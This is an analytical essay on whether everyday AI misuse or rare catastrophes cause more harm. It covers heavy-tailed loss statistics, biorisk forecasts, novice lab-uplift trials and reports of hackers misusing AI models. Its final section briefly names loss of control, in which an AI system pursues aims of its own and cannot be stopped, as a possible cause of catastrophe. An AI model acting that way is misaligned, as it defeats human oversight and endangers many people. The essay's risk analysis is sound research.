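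There are reasons to doubt the finding about skill. The score partly measures how much the model contributed, and an expert may need less help than a beginner, so the score could understate the effect of skill. Also, if Anthropic noticed unskilled hackers only when they did something alarming, but noticed skilled ones more readily, skill would seem less important among the 832 people in the study than it is among hackers in general. The study has no comparable correlation from before hackers had AI, so it can't show how much has changed. Still, it gives developers a good reason not to ignore a suspicious account just because its owner seems to be an amateur.

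### Whether AI lets ordinary people in

If AI can replace technical skill, people who lacked the skill to do serious damage may start to do it. The original experts' share of the harm might then shrink. But AI also helps the experts do more, so their share could just as well grow.

Suppose that 1,000 expert criminals each commit 10 serious frauds a year, and another 20,000 people want to commit fraud but don't know how. If AI doubles the experts' output and lets each of the others commit one fraud a year, each group commits 20,000, and the experts' share falls from 100% to 50%. If AI instead raises the experts' output to 100 frauds each, they commit 100,000 of the 120,000 frauds, or 83%. The experts' share therefore depends on whether AI helps experts or beginners more, and on how many people would commit fraud if they knew how.

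In both versions, 21,000 people commit all the frauds. They would be about one in 57,000 of 1.2 billion users. Adding the beginners makes the high-risk minority 21 times as large, but everyone else still commits no fraud. Uplift can reduce the old experts' share of the harm without making the majority claim true. The claim would be true only if AI enabled so many people that they were no longer a minority, or if the harm were something that many people do by accident.

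The evidence on which group gains more is mixed. Anthropic thinks AI has largely removed the gap in labour and tools between governments and lone hackers. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. He also built a database of people linked to a political movement, searchable by name. Anthropic believes campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. Guru and colleagues report that more people with low or middling skill used Claude during live attacks in the second half of their study, but don't give numbers.

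OpenAI reached a more modest conclusion about a year earlier. According to a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it found that most bad actors were using AI to speed up their old methods and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. Models have improved a lot since then, so both companies may have been right at the time. Anthropic also partly agrees with OpenAI, saying that the attacks in its cases were familiar ones and that AI mainly made them cheaper.

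Few of the people in these cases were ordinary users. Two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. Four fifths of the 832 banned accounts used Claude Code, a tool for programmers. AI may so far have done more to help moderately skilled people become capable actors than to help complete beginners do so. It's hard to be sure, because a beginner who tried and failed would be less likely to appear in a report.

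AI also can't supply everything a large operation needs. The scam centres had staff, payment systems and money for advertisements, and the most successful propaganda used a radio station or accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Someone who gets only a model still lacks these things, so the biggest frauds and propaganda campaigns should stay concentrated among organisations for a while. Lacking them should matter less for hacking, where one person with a computer can already reach a company's data.

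Before Grok could make fake nudes, plenty of people were already willing to make them, and the main obstacle was a lack of skill. Far fewer people are likely to want to run a scam centre or break into an airline. AI will probably enlarge the minority who commit crimes like those and make them harder to recognise by their skill, but they will still cause nearly all the harm.

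## Why counting cases misleads when losses are heavy-tailed

Rose could compare groups by counting cases because one heart attack is about as bad as another. The counts are also stable. If a region expects 10,000 independent heart attacks a year, the actual total will typically differ by about 100, or 1%, and no single patient can change it much.

A few epidemics have caused most of the deaths from epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median was 76,000 deaths and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu it accounts for 74%. Preventing the 36 smallest epidemics would have halved the number of epidemics but saved less than 1% of the lives. Cirillo and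 Taleb warn against comparing deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents or heart attacks, and heart attacks were Rose's main subject.

### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for heavy-tailed losses takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land. In a Pareto distribution,

fraction of events larger than x = (m/x)^α

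where m is the smallest loss that counts and the exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. Each time x doubles, the number of events above it falls by a factor of 2^α. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the share of the total loss that comes from the largest events. Let p now stand for a fraction of events, such as the largest 1%. These are the events above a threshold of m × p^(−1/α). If α is greater than 1, the average loss above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so the average among the largest events is p^(−1/α) times the average for all events. Multiplying this by p, the fraction of events involved, gives

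share of total loss from the largest fraction p of events = p^(1 − 1/α)

| α | Share of total loss from the largest 1% of events |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite and the formula no longer applies. This is because at α = 1, losses of $2–4 million are half as common as losses of $1–2 million but twice as large, so both bands add the same amount to the total. The $4–8 million band also adds that amount, as does every doubling after that. Below α = 1, each band adds more than the one before.

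Real losses have an upper limit, since a disease can't kill more people than there are. In practice, an estimate of α below 1 means that the average loss depends mostly on where that limit lies, and therefore on events larger than any on record.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that growth can make pandemic deaths heavy-tailed even when the growth rates aren't. Suppose every outbreak starts with one case and doubles each week, and health workers stop half of the remaining outbreaks each week. Half as many outbreaks then reach each successive doubling, which gives a tail exponent α of 1, and about one outbreak in a million reaches a million cases. If health workers stop 60% a week, α rises to 1.3 and only one outbreak in 90 million gets that far. If they stop 40%, α falls to 0.7 and one in 27,000 does. A population strategy that modestly improves the response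 to every outbreak, including the many that would have stayed small anyway, can therefore prevent most of the extreme ones.

### Why the past usually looks reassuring

Suppose one kind of accident kills 100 people in a normal year, and each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million. The true average is 1,100 deaths a year. But there is about a 95% chance that 50 years of records will contain no disaster, in which case the recorded average will be 100, 11 times too low. If the records contain one disaster, the average will be 20,100, about 18 times too high. These errors would cancel out over many such records, but we have only one, and it will probably understate the risk.

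Likewise, in a Pareto distribution with α = 1.15, more than 90% of events are smaller than the average event. Taleb and Sandis (2013) examine how this affects incentives in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. People whose employers judge them on past results, and who don't bear the losses from disasters, can do well by taking risks that rarely go wrong. By the same reasoning, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that an AI developer has been careful, because a careless one would probably have had the same record.

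Records also tend to understate how concentrated the losses are. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, in which the largest 1% of events hold 66% of the total. In samples of 1,000 events, the largest 1% held only 41% on average. Even in samples of 100 million events, their share was 61%.

Statisticians try to correct for this by fitting a curve to the large events on record and calculating the average from the curve. The result depends on whether the curve is right where few or no events have been recorded.

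### Terrorism

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated an exponent of 2.38 for how common attacks of each size are. The exponent for how many attacks exceed a given size, α, is one less, or about 1.4. At that value, the deadliest 1% of these larger attacks would account for a little over a quarter of the deaths. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of the deaths from all 9,101 attacks. Deaths from terrorism are therefore heavy-tailed, but much less so than deaths from epidemics.

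Clauset and colleagues concluded that the largest attacks aren't outliers, because one curve fits both large and small attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested this on a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, fitted several curves to the other attacks with at least ten deaths, and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size in those 40 years. Two curves whose tails eventually fall off faster than a Pareto tail gave 11% (the log-normal) and 19%. A Pareto tail gave 30%, or 35% when they also let the data determine where the tail began.

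The threefold range comes from the choice of curve, and there wasn't enough data to tell which curve was right. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but in the later analysis it fitted about as well as the Pareto. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave a lighter tail (α about 1.9) but a higher chance of such an attack (53%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%). The estimates of α from that database clustered around two values, so both figures are rather uncertain.

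These calculations also assume that attacks are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), in the journal that published the study, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought it unlikely to hold over the long term, because technology and politics change.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb estimated α at about 0.6 for the 25 epidemics on their list with more than 200,000 deaths. An α that low implies an infinite average, so they used the world's population as an upper limit. They stretched the scale of deaths so that the limit lay at infinity, fitted a curve to the stretched data, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for large epidemics, against a recorded average of 13.9 million. In their earlier paper on wars, *On the statistical properties and tail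 risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the corrected average was up to almost three times the recorded average when they included smaller wars.

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the mathematician Álvaro Corral disputes both the curve and the limit. He showed that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, could explain the same 72 epidemics. A Pareto tail did as well only for the 21 largest. The estimate of α also kept rising as he raised the cut-off for a large epidemic, as it would if the data were log-normal.

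In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) later argued that the way Cirillo and Taleb impose the limit piles up probability just below it, as though an epidemic that killed almost everyone were especially likely. Corral then kept α at 0.62 and calculated the average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people under different assumptions about how the tail ends.

| How the tail ends | Average deaths |
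| --- | --- |
| Falls off gradually from around 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Falls off gradually from around 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Stops abruptly at the world's population | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's method | 26.5 million |
| Moves all the probability beyond the limit to the limit itself | 29.9 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's figure is lower than 26.5 million because Corral used a simplified version of their curve. The recorded average, about 14 million, is in the middle of this range. The record of past epidemics could therefore understate or overstate the true average, and a record that includes the Black Death may be one of the unlucky histories. Corral concludes that the problem is the shortage of data on the largest epidemics, not the infinite average.

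Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the limit by studying deaths per year as a share of the world's population. This rate has no maximum. A disease that killed everyone in a month, for example, would have a rate of 1,200% a year. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, but knew both the death toll and the duration for only 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments would have affected the results. Their estimate of α was 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's.

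Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold over the centuries while the shape of the tail stayed about the same, so whatever reduced the number of epidemics also made extreme ones less frequent. At the rate of new epidemics around 1918, one as intense as the 1918 flu would occur about once every 91 years, compared with about once every 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019.

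### Data breaches and online crime

Researchers have measured the tail of cyber losses mostly by counting stolen personal records. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated α at 0.7, give or take 0.1. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) analysed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. These were fewer than a tenth of all breaches between 2007 and early 2015 but accounted for 99% of the stolen records. The tail also grew heavier, with α falling from 0.57 to 0.37.

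Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size. They put it at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. The maximum makes the average finite, but the average still depends heavily on the model. If α and the maximum had stayed constant, the average large breach would have been about 3 million records. In their preferred model, where both changed over time, it was twice that by 2015.

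A stolen record may do no harm, so financial losses are a better measure where data on them exist. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints about cybercrime in France, most of them about fraud, and its estimates imply an α of about 1.2. With that α, the average loss is finite, but the largest 1% of losses in the tail would still make up about two fifths of the tail's total. However, only a small number of the complaints included usable figures.

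Other data on financial losses have the same weakness. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) could use only 3,792 of the 132,126 cyber incidents in a commercial database, because the rest lacked either the amount lost or details of the company. Companies are reluctant to report such losses, and nobody knows whether unreported incidents resemble reported ones.

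### Severity, independence and learning from experience

Heavy-tailed losses undermine two of the conditions under which a low-risk majority accounts for most of the harm, namely that cases are similar in severity and independent of each other. They also undermine Rose's assumption that people can learn about risk by watching how often harm occurs.

The formula for shares of cases can account for severity by multiplying the relative risk by k, which is how many times worse the average case from the high-risk group is than one from everyone else. But k depends on averages, and Corral puts the average death toll of a large epidemic at anywhere from about 3 million to 30 million. If k is uncertain by a factor of ten, the high-risk group's share of the harm could be 10% or 53%, so we couldn't tell whether that group causes most of it.

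Losses are not independent, because one event can harm many victims, as in an epidemic. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes separate cyber losses as "tail-dependent", which means that extreme losses tend to occur together. An insurer with a thousand corporate customers may therefore have to pay many of them in the same month.

Heavy-tailed losses also make it harder to learn from experience whether a measure worked. Rose could tell by counting heart attacks over a few years. But suppose a government adopts a policy that halves the annual risk of a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, from one in 400 to one in 800. The chance of getting through the next century without one rises from 78% to 88%, so a century without one would be likely whether or not the policy worked.

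Frequent small attacks may still help us learn about rare large ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares terrorist attacks with earthquakes, which seismologists study in this way. The method works if the same process produces both small and large attacks. It would be much less useful if AI made possible a kind of attack that has no small version in the records.

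The legal scholar Kolt (2024) calls rare, hard-to-predict AI disasters "algorithmic black swans" and argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes. An accurate estimate of expected harm would already count those outcomes in full. But when losses are heavy-tailed, an estimate based on past losses will usually be too low, so some extra weight is a reasonable correction, though how much to add is a matter of judgement.

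### Extreme events and identifiable actors

A heavy tail means that a few events do most of the harm. It is not by itself a reason to favour the high-risk strategy, because α describes how losses are spread across events, not across the people who cause them. Nuclear war and a natural pandemic could each kill many millions. Only a handful of governments could start the war, whereas the pandemic could begin with almost anyone who catches a virus from an animal.

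The table applies this to AI with invented numbers.

| | Capable groups | Ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Chance that each causes a catastrophe in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In this example, an ordinary user has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. A capable group is a million times as dangerous, but ordinary users still account for half the expected catastrophes. If the risk from capable groups stayed the same, ordinary users would account for 91% at a chance of 1 in a billion and 9% at 1 in 100 billion. Nobody can measure such small chances directly. A chance of 1 in a billion implies about one catastrophe a year, so five years without one would practically rule it out. But five such years would be quite likely at either 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion. Even catastrophes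 could therefore come mostly from low-risk users, and a record without any catastrophes can't rule this out.

An average risk of 1 in 10 billion per user could come entirely from 100,000 malicious users with a one-in-a-million chance each, rather than from every user being slightly dangerous. Those 100,000 would be a high-risk group in principle, even if the developer couldn't identify them and had to put safeguards on everyone's account.

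Research on past losses is mixed on whether anyone could identify the source of extreme events in advance. According to Clauset and Woodard, the heavy-tailed pattern in terrorism doesn't seem to depend on a group's size, age or experience. A government that watched only large, established groups could therefore miss some of the worst attacks, although those groups could still cause most of them by attacking more often. Whether an attack is international is more informative. International attacks made up only 12% of the database but had a heavier tail, with α about 0.9. With data breaches, the likely victims are easier to identify than the likely culprits. Wheatley and colleagues found that both the frequency and the size of breaches rise with an organisation's size to the power 0.6, so a company ten times as large as another would have about four times as many breaches, each about four times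 as big.

If nobody can predict which attack will be catastrophic, preventing attacks in general is a way to prevent catastrophes. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September in the decade from 2012 if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4–12% if there were 400. This supports broad prevention, provided that it stops potentially large attacks as often as small ones, which a safeguard that deters only amateurs might not do. In the table, the capable groups cause half the catastrophes. If their catastrophes were on average ten times as deadly as those of ordinary users, they would account for 91% of the expected deaths.

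## How much expected harm AI-enabled catastrophes add

A table of invented numbers can show that catastrophes might cause more deaths than everyday misuse of AI, but whether they do depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much AI adds to that likelihood, and how many people would die. Researchers have studied these questions mostly for epidemics, because a virus can spread far beyond the people its maker could reach directly. They can't count AI-enabled epidemics the way Rose counted heart attacks, so they rely on forecasts and on experiments that test some of the steps involved in causing one.

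### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalists with outstanding forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how the answer would change if AI passed certain tests, or if companies and governments took certain precautions. The table shows the median expert's answers, as reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

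| Assumption | Annual probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but developers protect their models against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' forecast would then be 1.5%. But seeing a model pass so early might have convinced some of them that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought.

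*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. This time an outbreak also counted if it did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. "Human-caused" outbreaks include accidents such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the 0.3% is deliberate misuse, and only part of that involves AI.

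*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a narrower danger, that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimate combines how many people could make such a virus, how many would try, how many attempts would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill (2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million). Without further help from AI, Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year and the expected deaths at 2,000 a year. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helped attackers to plan, the chance would rise to about 1% and the expected deaths to 14,000. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000 for the same scenario.

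In that scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. But Righetti assumes that no more than about one in three million of them tries in any year, and that one attack in five starts an epidemic. On those figures, the 14,000 expected deaths a year come from an average of one attacker about every 20 years, which is a very different pattern from Rose's.

### What models do for novices in a laboratory

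Experiments can partly answer whether AI could turn graduates into virologists. On computer-based work, it seems to help a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did with them.

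The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do the work by hand. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The scientists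 who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

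So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For those tasks, the confidence interval extends to a 2.6-fold improvement, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. That is roughly the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario. The trial therefore makes such a gain unlikely for mid-2025 models but doesn't quite rule it out. Influenza is also harder to make, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

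If AI made 1.4 times as many people capable of building a virus and changed nothing else, Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year would rise to about 2,800. The fourfold or fivefold gains on written work would suggest a much larger increase. Some of the difference probably comes from skills that are hard to learn by reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made frequent mistakes on one of the tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice them.

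Even the laboratory work differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to hide from the police. This made the work easier than it would be for a criminal, but a criminal could take longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than the AI group, two fifths of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

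### The newest models

Those models are now well over a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, concludes that the two could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that they couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, both in version 5.1 and in version 5.2, which was released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable is available to the general public because of its safeguards on biology and hacking.

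OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The technology site Notebookcheck reports a rating one level lower, "High", for biology and chemistry.

Anthropic now says its models can give roughly the kind of help that Hong and colleagues looked for in mid-2025 and didn't clearly find. Models have improved since then, but "meaningfully help" is also a lower standard than finishing the work in a laboratory. Neither company's rating gives the probability of an attack. The ratings also describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied, and users of the public version would have to get past those safeguards.

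### A break-even calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyday AI harm kills 10,000 people a year and that an AI-enabled catastrophe would kill 10 million. The expected deaths from catastrophes are the annual probability multiplied by 10 million. The two kinds of harm are therefore equal when

annual probability = 10,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.1%

If the probability is higher than that, catastrophes cause more expected deaths, and if it is lower, everyday harm does.

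Ten thousand deaths would be about one per 100,000 users, since a billion or more people use AI. Nobody knows whether the true number is close to ten thousand. The search of American news reports for 2025 found only four people harmed in cases of suicide or violence involving chatbots, but such a search would miss almost everyone who died after following bad medical advice.

A more realistic calculation uses the forecasts, minus the 0.3% risk that the experts gave without any special assumption about AI. The next table shows expected deaths a year for three forecasts and three death tolls. The tolls are the smallest that counts in the forecasting question, Righetti's estimate, and the hypothetical 10 million.

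| Probability added by AI | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points: AI helps non-experts, but with safeguards and DNA screening | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 points: AI makes novices five times as successful in the laboratory | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1.2 points: AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1,200 | 30,000 | 120,000 |

The middle row comes from Parry and colleagues. In their study, the median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when forecasters assumed that a future trial would find a fivefold effect. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, and it leaves out some of AI's contribution because the 0.3% already includes whatever help the experts expected from AI by 2028.

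If everyday harm killed 10,000 people a year, it would exceed catastrophic harm in four of the nine cases, equal it in two and fall short in three. If it killed 100 a year, it would not exceed catastrophic harm in any of them. The comparison therefore depends as much on the everyday death toll, which hardly anyone has tried to measure, as on the forecasts.

The size of the epidemic matters just as much, but the forecasters estimated only the probability that it would exceed a minimum size. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports older forecasts for a far larger event, a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. For the years to 2030, superforecasters put the risk at 0.04% a year and experts at 0.18%, though there were only 14 experts. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the forecasts imply at least 32,000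 and 144,000 expected deaths a year, respectively.

The experts' figure is hard to reconcile with the newer panel's. If human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people have a probability of 0.3% a year, and engineered ones that kill more than 80 million have a probability of 0.18%, then over half of the human-caused epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths would also pass 80 million. The tail exponent of about 0.6 that researchers have estimated for past epidemics implies that fewer than 2% would. An engineered virus could be worse than a natural one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one panel's estimate was far off.

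Uncertainty about the size of an epidemic also raises the average. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is log-normal with about that range, the average is around 60,000 to 80,000.

### Counting harm that isn't fatal

Most everyday harm from AI doesn't kill anyone, so a comparison of deaths leaves most of it out. Financial loss is the easiest part to include. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. At that rate, the $893 million of AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025 equals about 110 deaths, and the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion equals about 760, so neither would change the comparison much.

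Counting distress and humiliation could raise the break-even probability a great deal. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 10 million people a year suffer a serious but non-fatal harm, such as a fake nude picture or a mental breakdown that a chatbot made worse. If 1,000 such cases are as bad as one death, everyday harm doubles to the equivalent of 20,000 deaths, and the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills 10 million rises to 0.2%. If 100 cases are as bad as one death, everyday harm rises to the equivalent of 110,000 deaths and the break-even probability to 1.1%, close to the highest forecast in the table.

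Epidemics also make many people ill without killing them, so a consistent comparison should count non-fatal harm on both sides. If each death came with 100 serious illnesses, and 100 of those illnesses were as bad as one death, the epidemic's toll would double and the break-even probability would fall from 1.1% back to 0.55%.

### How far to trust the forecasters

All the probabilities in these calculations rest on judgement, and the forecasters have been wrong in both directions. They underestimated how soon a model would match the virologists, but overestimated how much models would help novices. Before Parry and colleagues told them the results of the laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Among the forecasters, the virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median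 was 16%.

The surprise had little effect on their forecasts of an epidemic. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have thought that most of the risk comes from experts, governments or accidents rather than novices, or they may have been reluctant to abandon their first number. Their answers to one follow-up question also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

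A government that spends nothing on preventing AI-enabled epidemics is acting as if their probability were below the break-even point, even if it has never estimated that probability. The calculation requires only a view about whether the probability is above or below that point, which was 0.1% a year for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The median forecast of 0.3% is above it, but a quarter of the forecasters chose 0.005% or less, and all these forecasts include epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. Well-informed people can therefore reasonably disagree about which kind of harm is larger.

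### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A more philosophical objection is that expected-harm calculations can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million annual chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as the hypothetical everyday toll. No evidence could distinguish one in a million from one in 100 million, so anyone could win the argument by asserting the larger number. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger describes a disaster so enormous that the victim hands over his wallet even though he doesn't believe the story.

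The epidemic forecasts aren't in that range. A risk of 0.1% to 1% a year is comparable to the risk of another flu as intense as that of 1918, which one estimate puts at about once in 400 years, and hardly anyone thinks it irrational to prepare for that. It is reasonable, as a precaution, to check whether a conclusion holds if the probability is ten times lower. The largest number in the table, 120,000 expected deaths a year, would fall to 12,000 and still exceed the everyday toll, but the 30,000 next to it would fall to 3,000, which is below that toll.

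Restricting access to AI and leaving it open both carry small chances of disaster. In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) considers the risk of catastrophic misuse serious enough to act on, but worries that broad or permanent restrictions on access to the best models would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Nobody knows how much restrictions on access would raise or lower that chance. But someone who counts a 1% chance of an epidemic as a reason for restrictions should also count a 1% chance that the restrictions help a government or a company seize power.

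### Obstacles that AI doesn't remove

An attacker needs a laboratory, materials and manual skill as well as advice. NTI, a security non-profit, reports that laboratory robots are not yet widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need human help. A better model may not get an attacker any further if they can't buy the materials without attracting attention.

But the estimates already allow for much of this. Righetti assumes that the authorities would catch or stop many attackers and that most attacks wouldn't start an epidemic. The forecasters in both surveys were estimating the chance of an actual epidemic, and most of the specialists among them knew how hard the work is. Reducing their figures again because lab work is hard would count the same obstacle twice.

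Practical obstacles also hold back some people much more than others. Ben_N thinks the most worrying people in the near term are those who already have some knowledge, access and the intent to do harm, such as state programmes and small teams with a laboratory. The trial of novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help these people. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define in research that nobody has done before. If AI helps experts more than novices, trials with students could keep showing no benefit from AI while the risk rose.

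### People whom AI is harming now

Some critics would object that focusing on hypothetical epidemics takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The timing of the harms strengthens this objection. Even if AI added 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, there would be an 89% chance that AI caused no epidemic in a decade. Over the same decade, everyday harms that killed 10,000 people a year would kill 100,000. A government that put all its effort into preventing epidemics would probably have no visible results, and would have left many people without help.

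On the other hand, nearly everyone who would die in an epidemic in 2028 is already alive, though we don't know who they are. Many people feel a stronger duty towards a victim they can name, and there are respectable moral arguments for that, but the preference would have to be very strong to outweigh the difference between 30,000 lives a year and 10,000.

The totals also don't show where effort would do the most good. If everyday harm is the smaller problem but much easier to prevent, the next million dollars might still save more lives there. The same advances that raise the risk of a catastrophe would probably also make everyday harm worse. Experts in the 2026 survey, for example, expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly and $46 billion if it progressed slowly.

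### Whose catastrophe

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe cover much more than misuse by users, such as someone starting an epidemic with a chatbot's help. Experts in the 2026 survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progressed slowly, and 1% if it came to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people. Spread over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, those forecasts amount to at least 140,000 expected deaths a year in the slow scenario and at least 1.8 million in the fast one, far more than any number in the table for epidemics.

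But these totals can't all be attributed to users. They may include loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims of its own and nobody can stop it, as well as wars, accidents and a seizure of power by the people who control the system. The survey doesn't break down the 10% catastrophe by cause. For a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, forecasters most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the likely cause, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate weaponisation by people less often.

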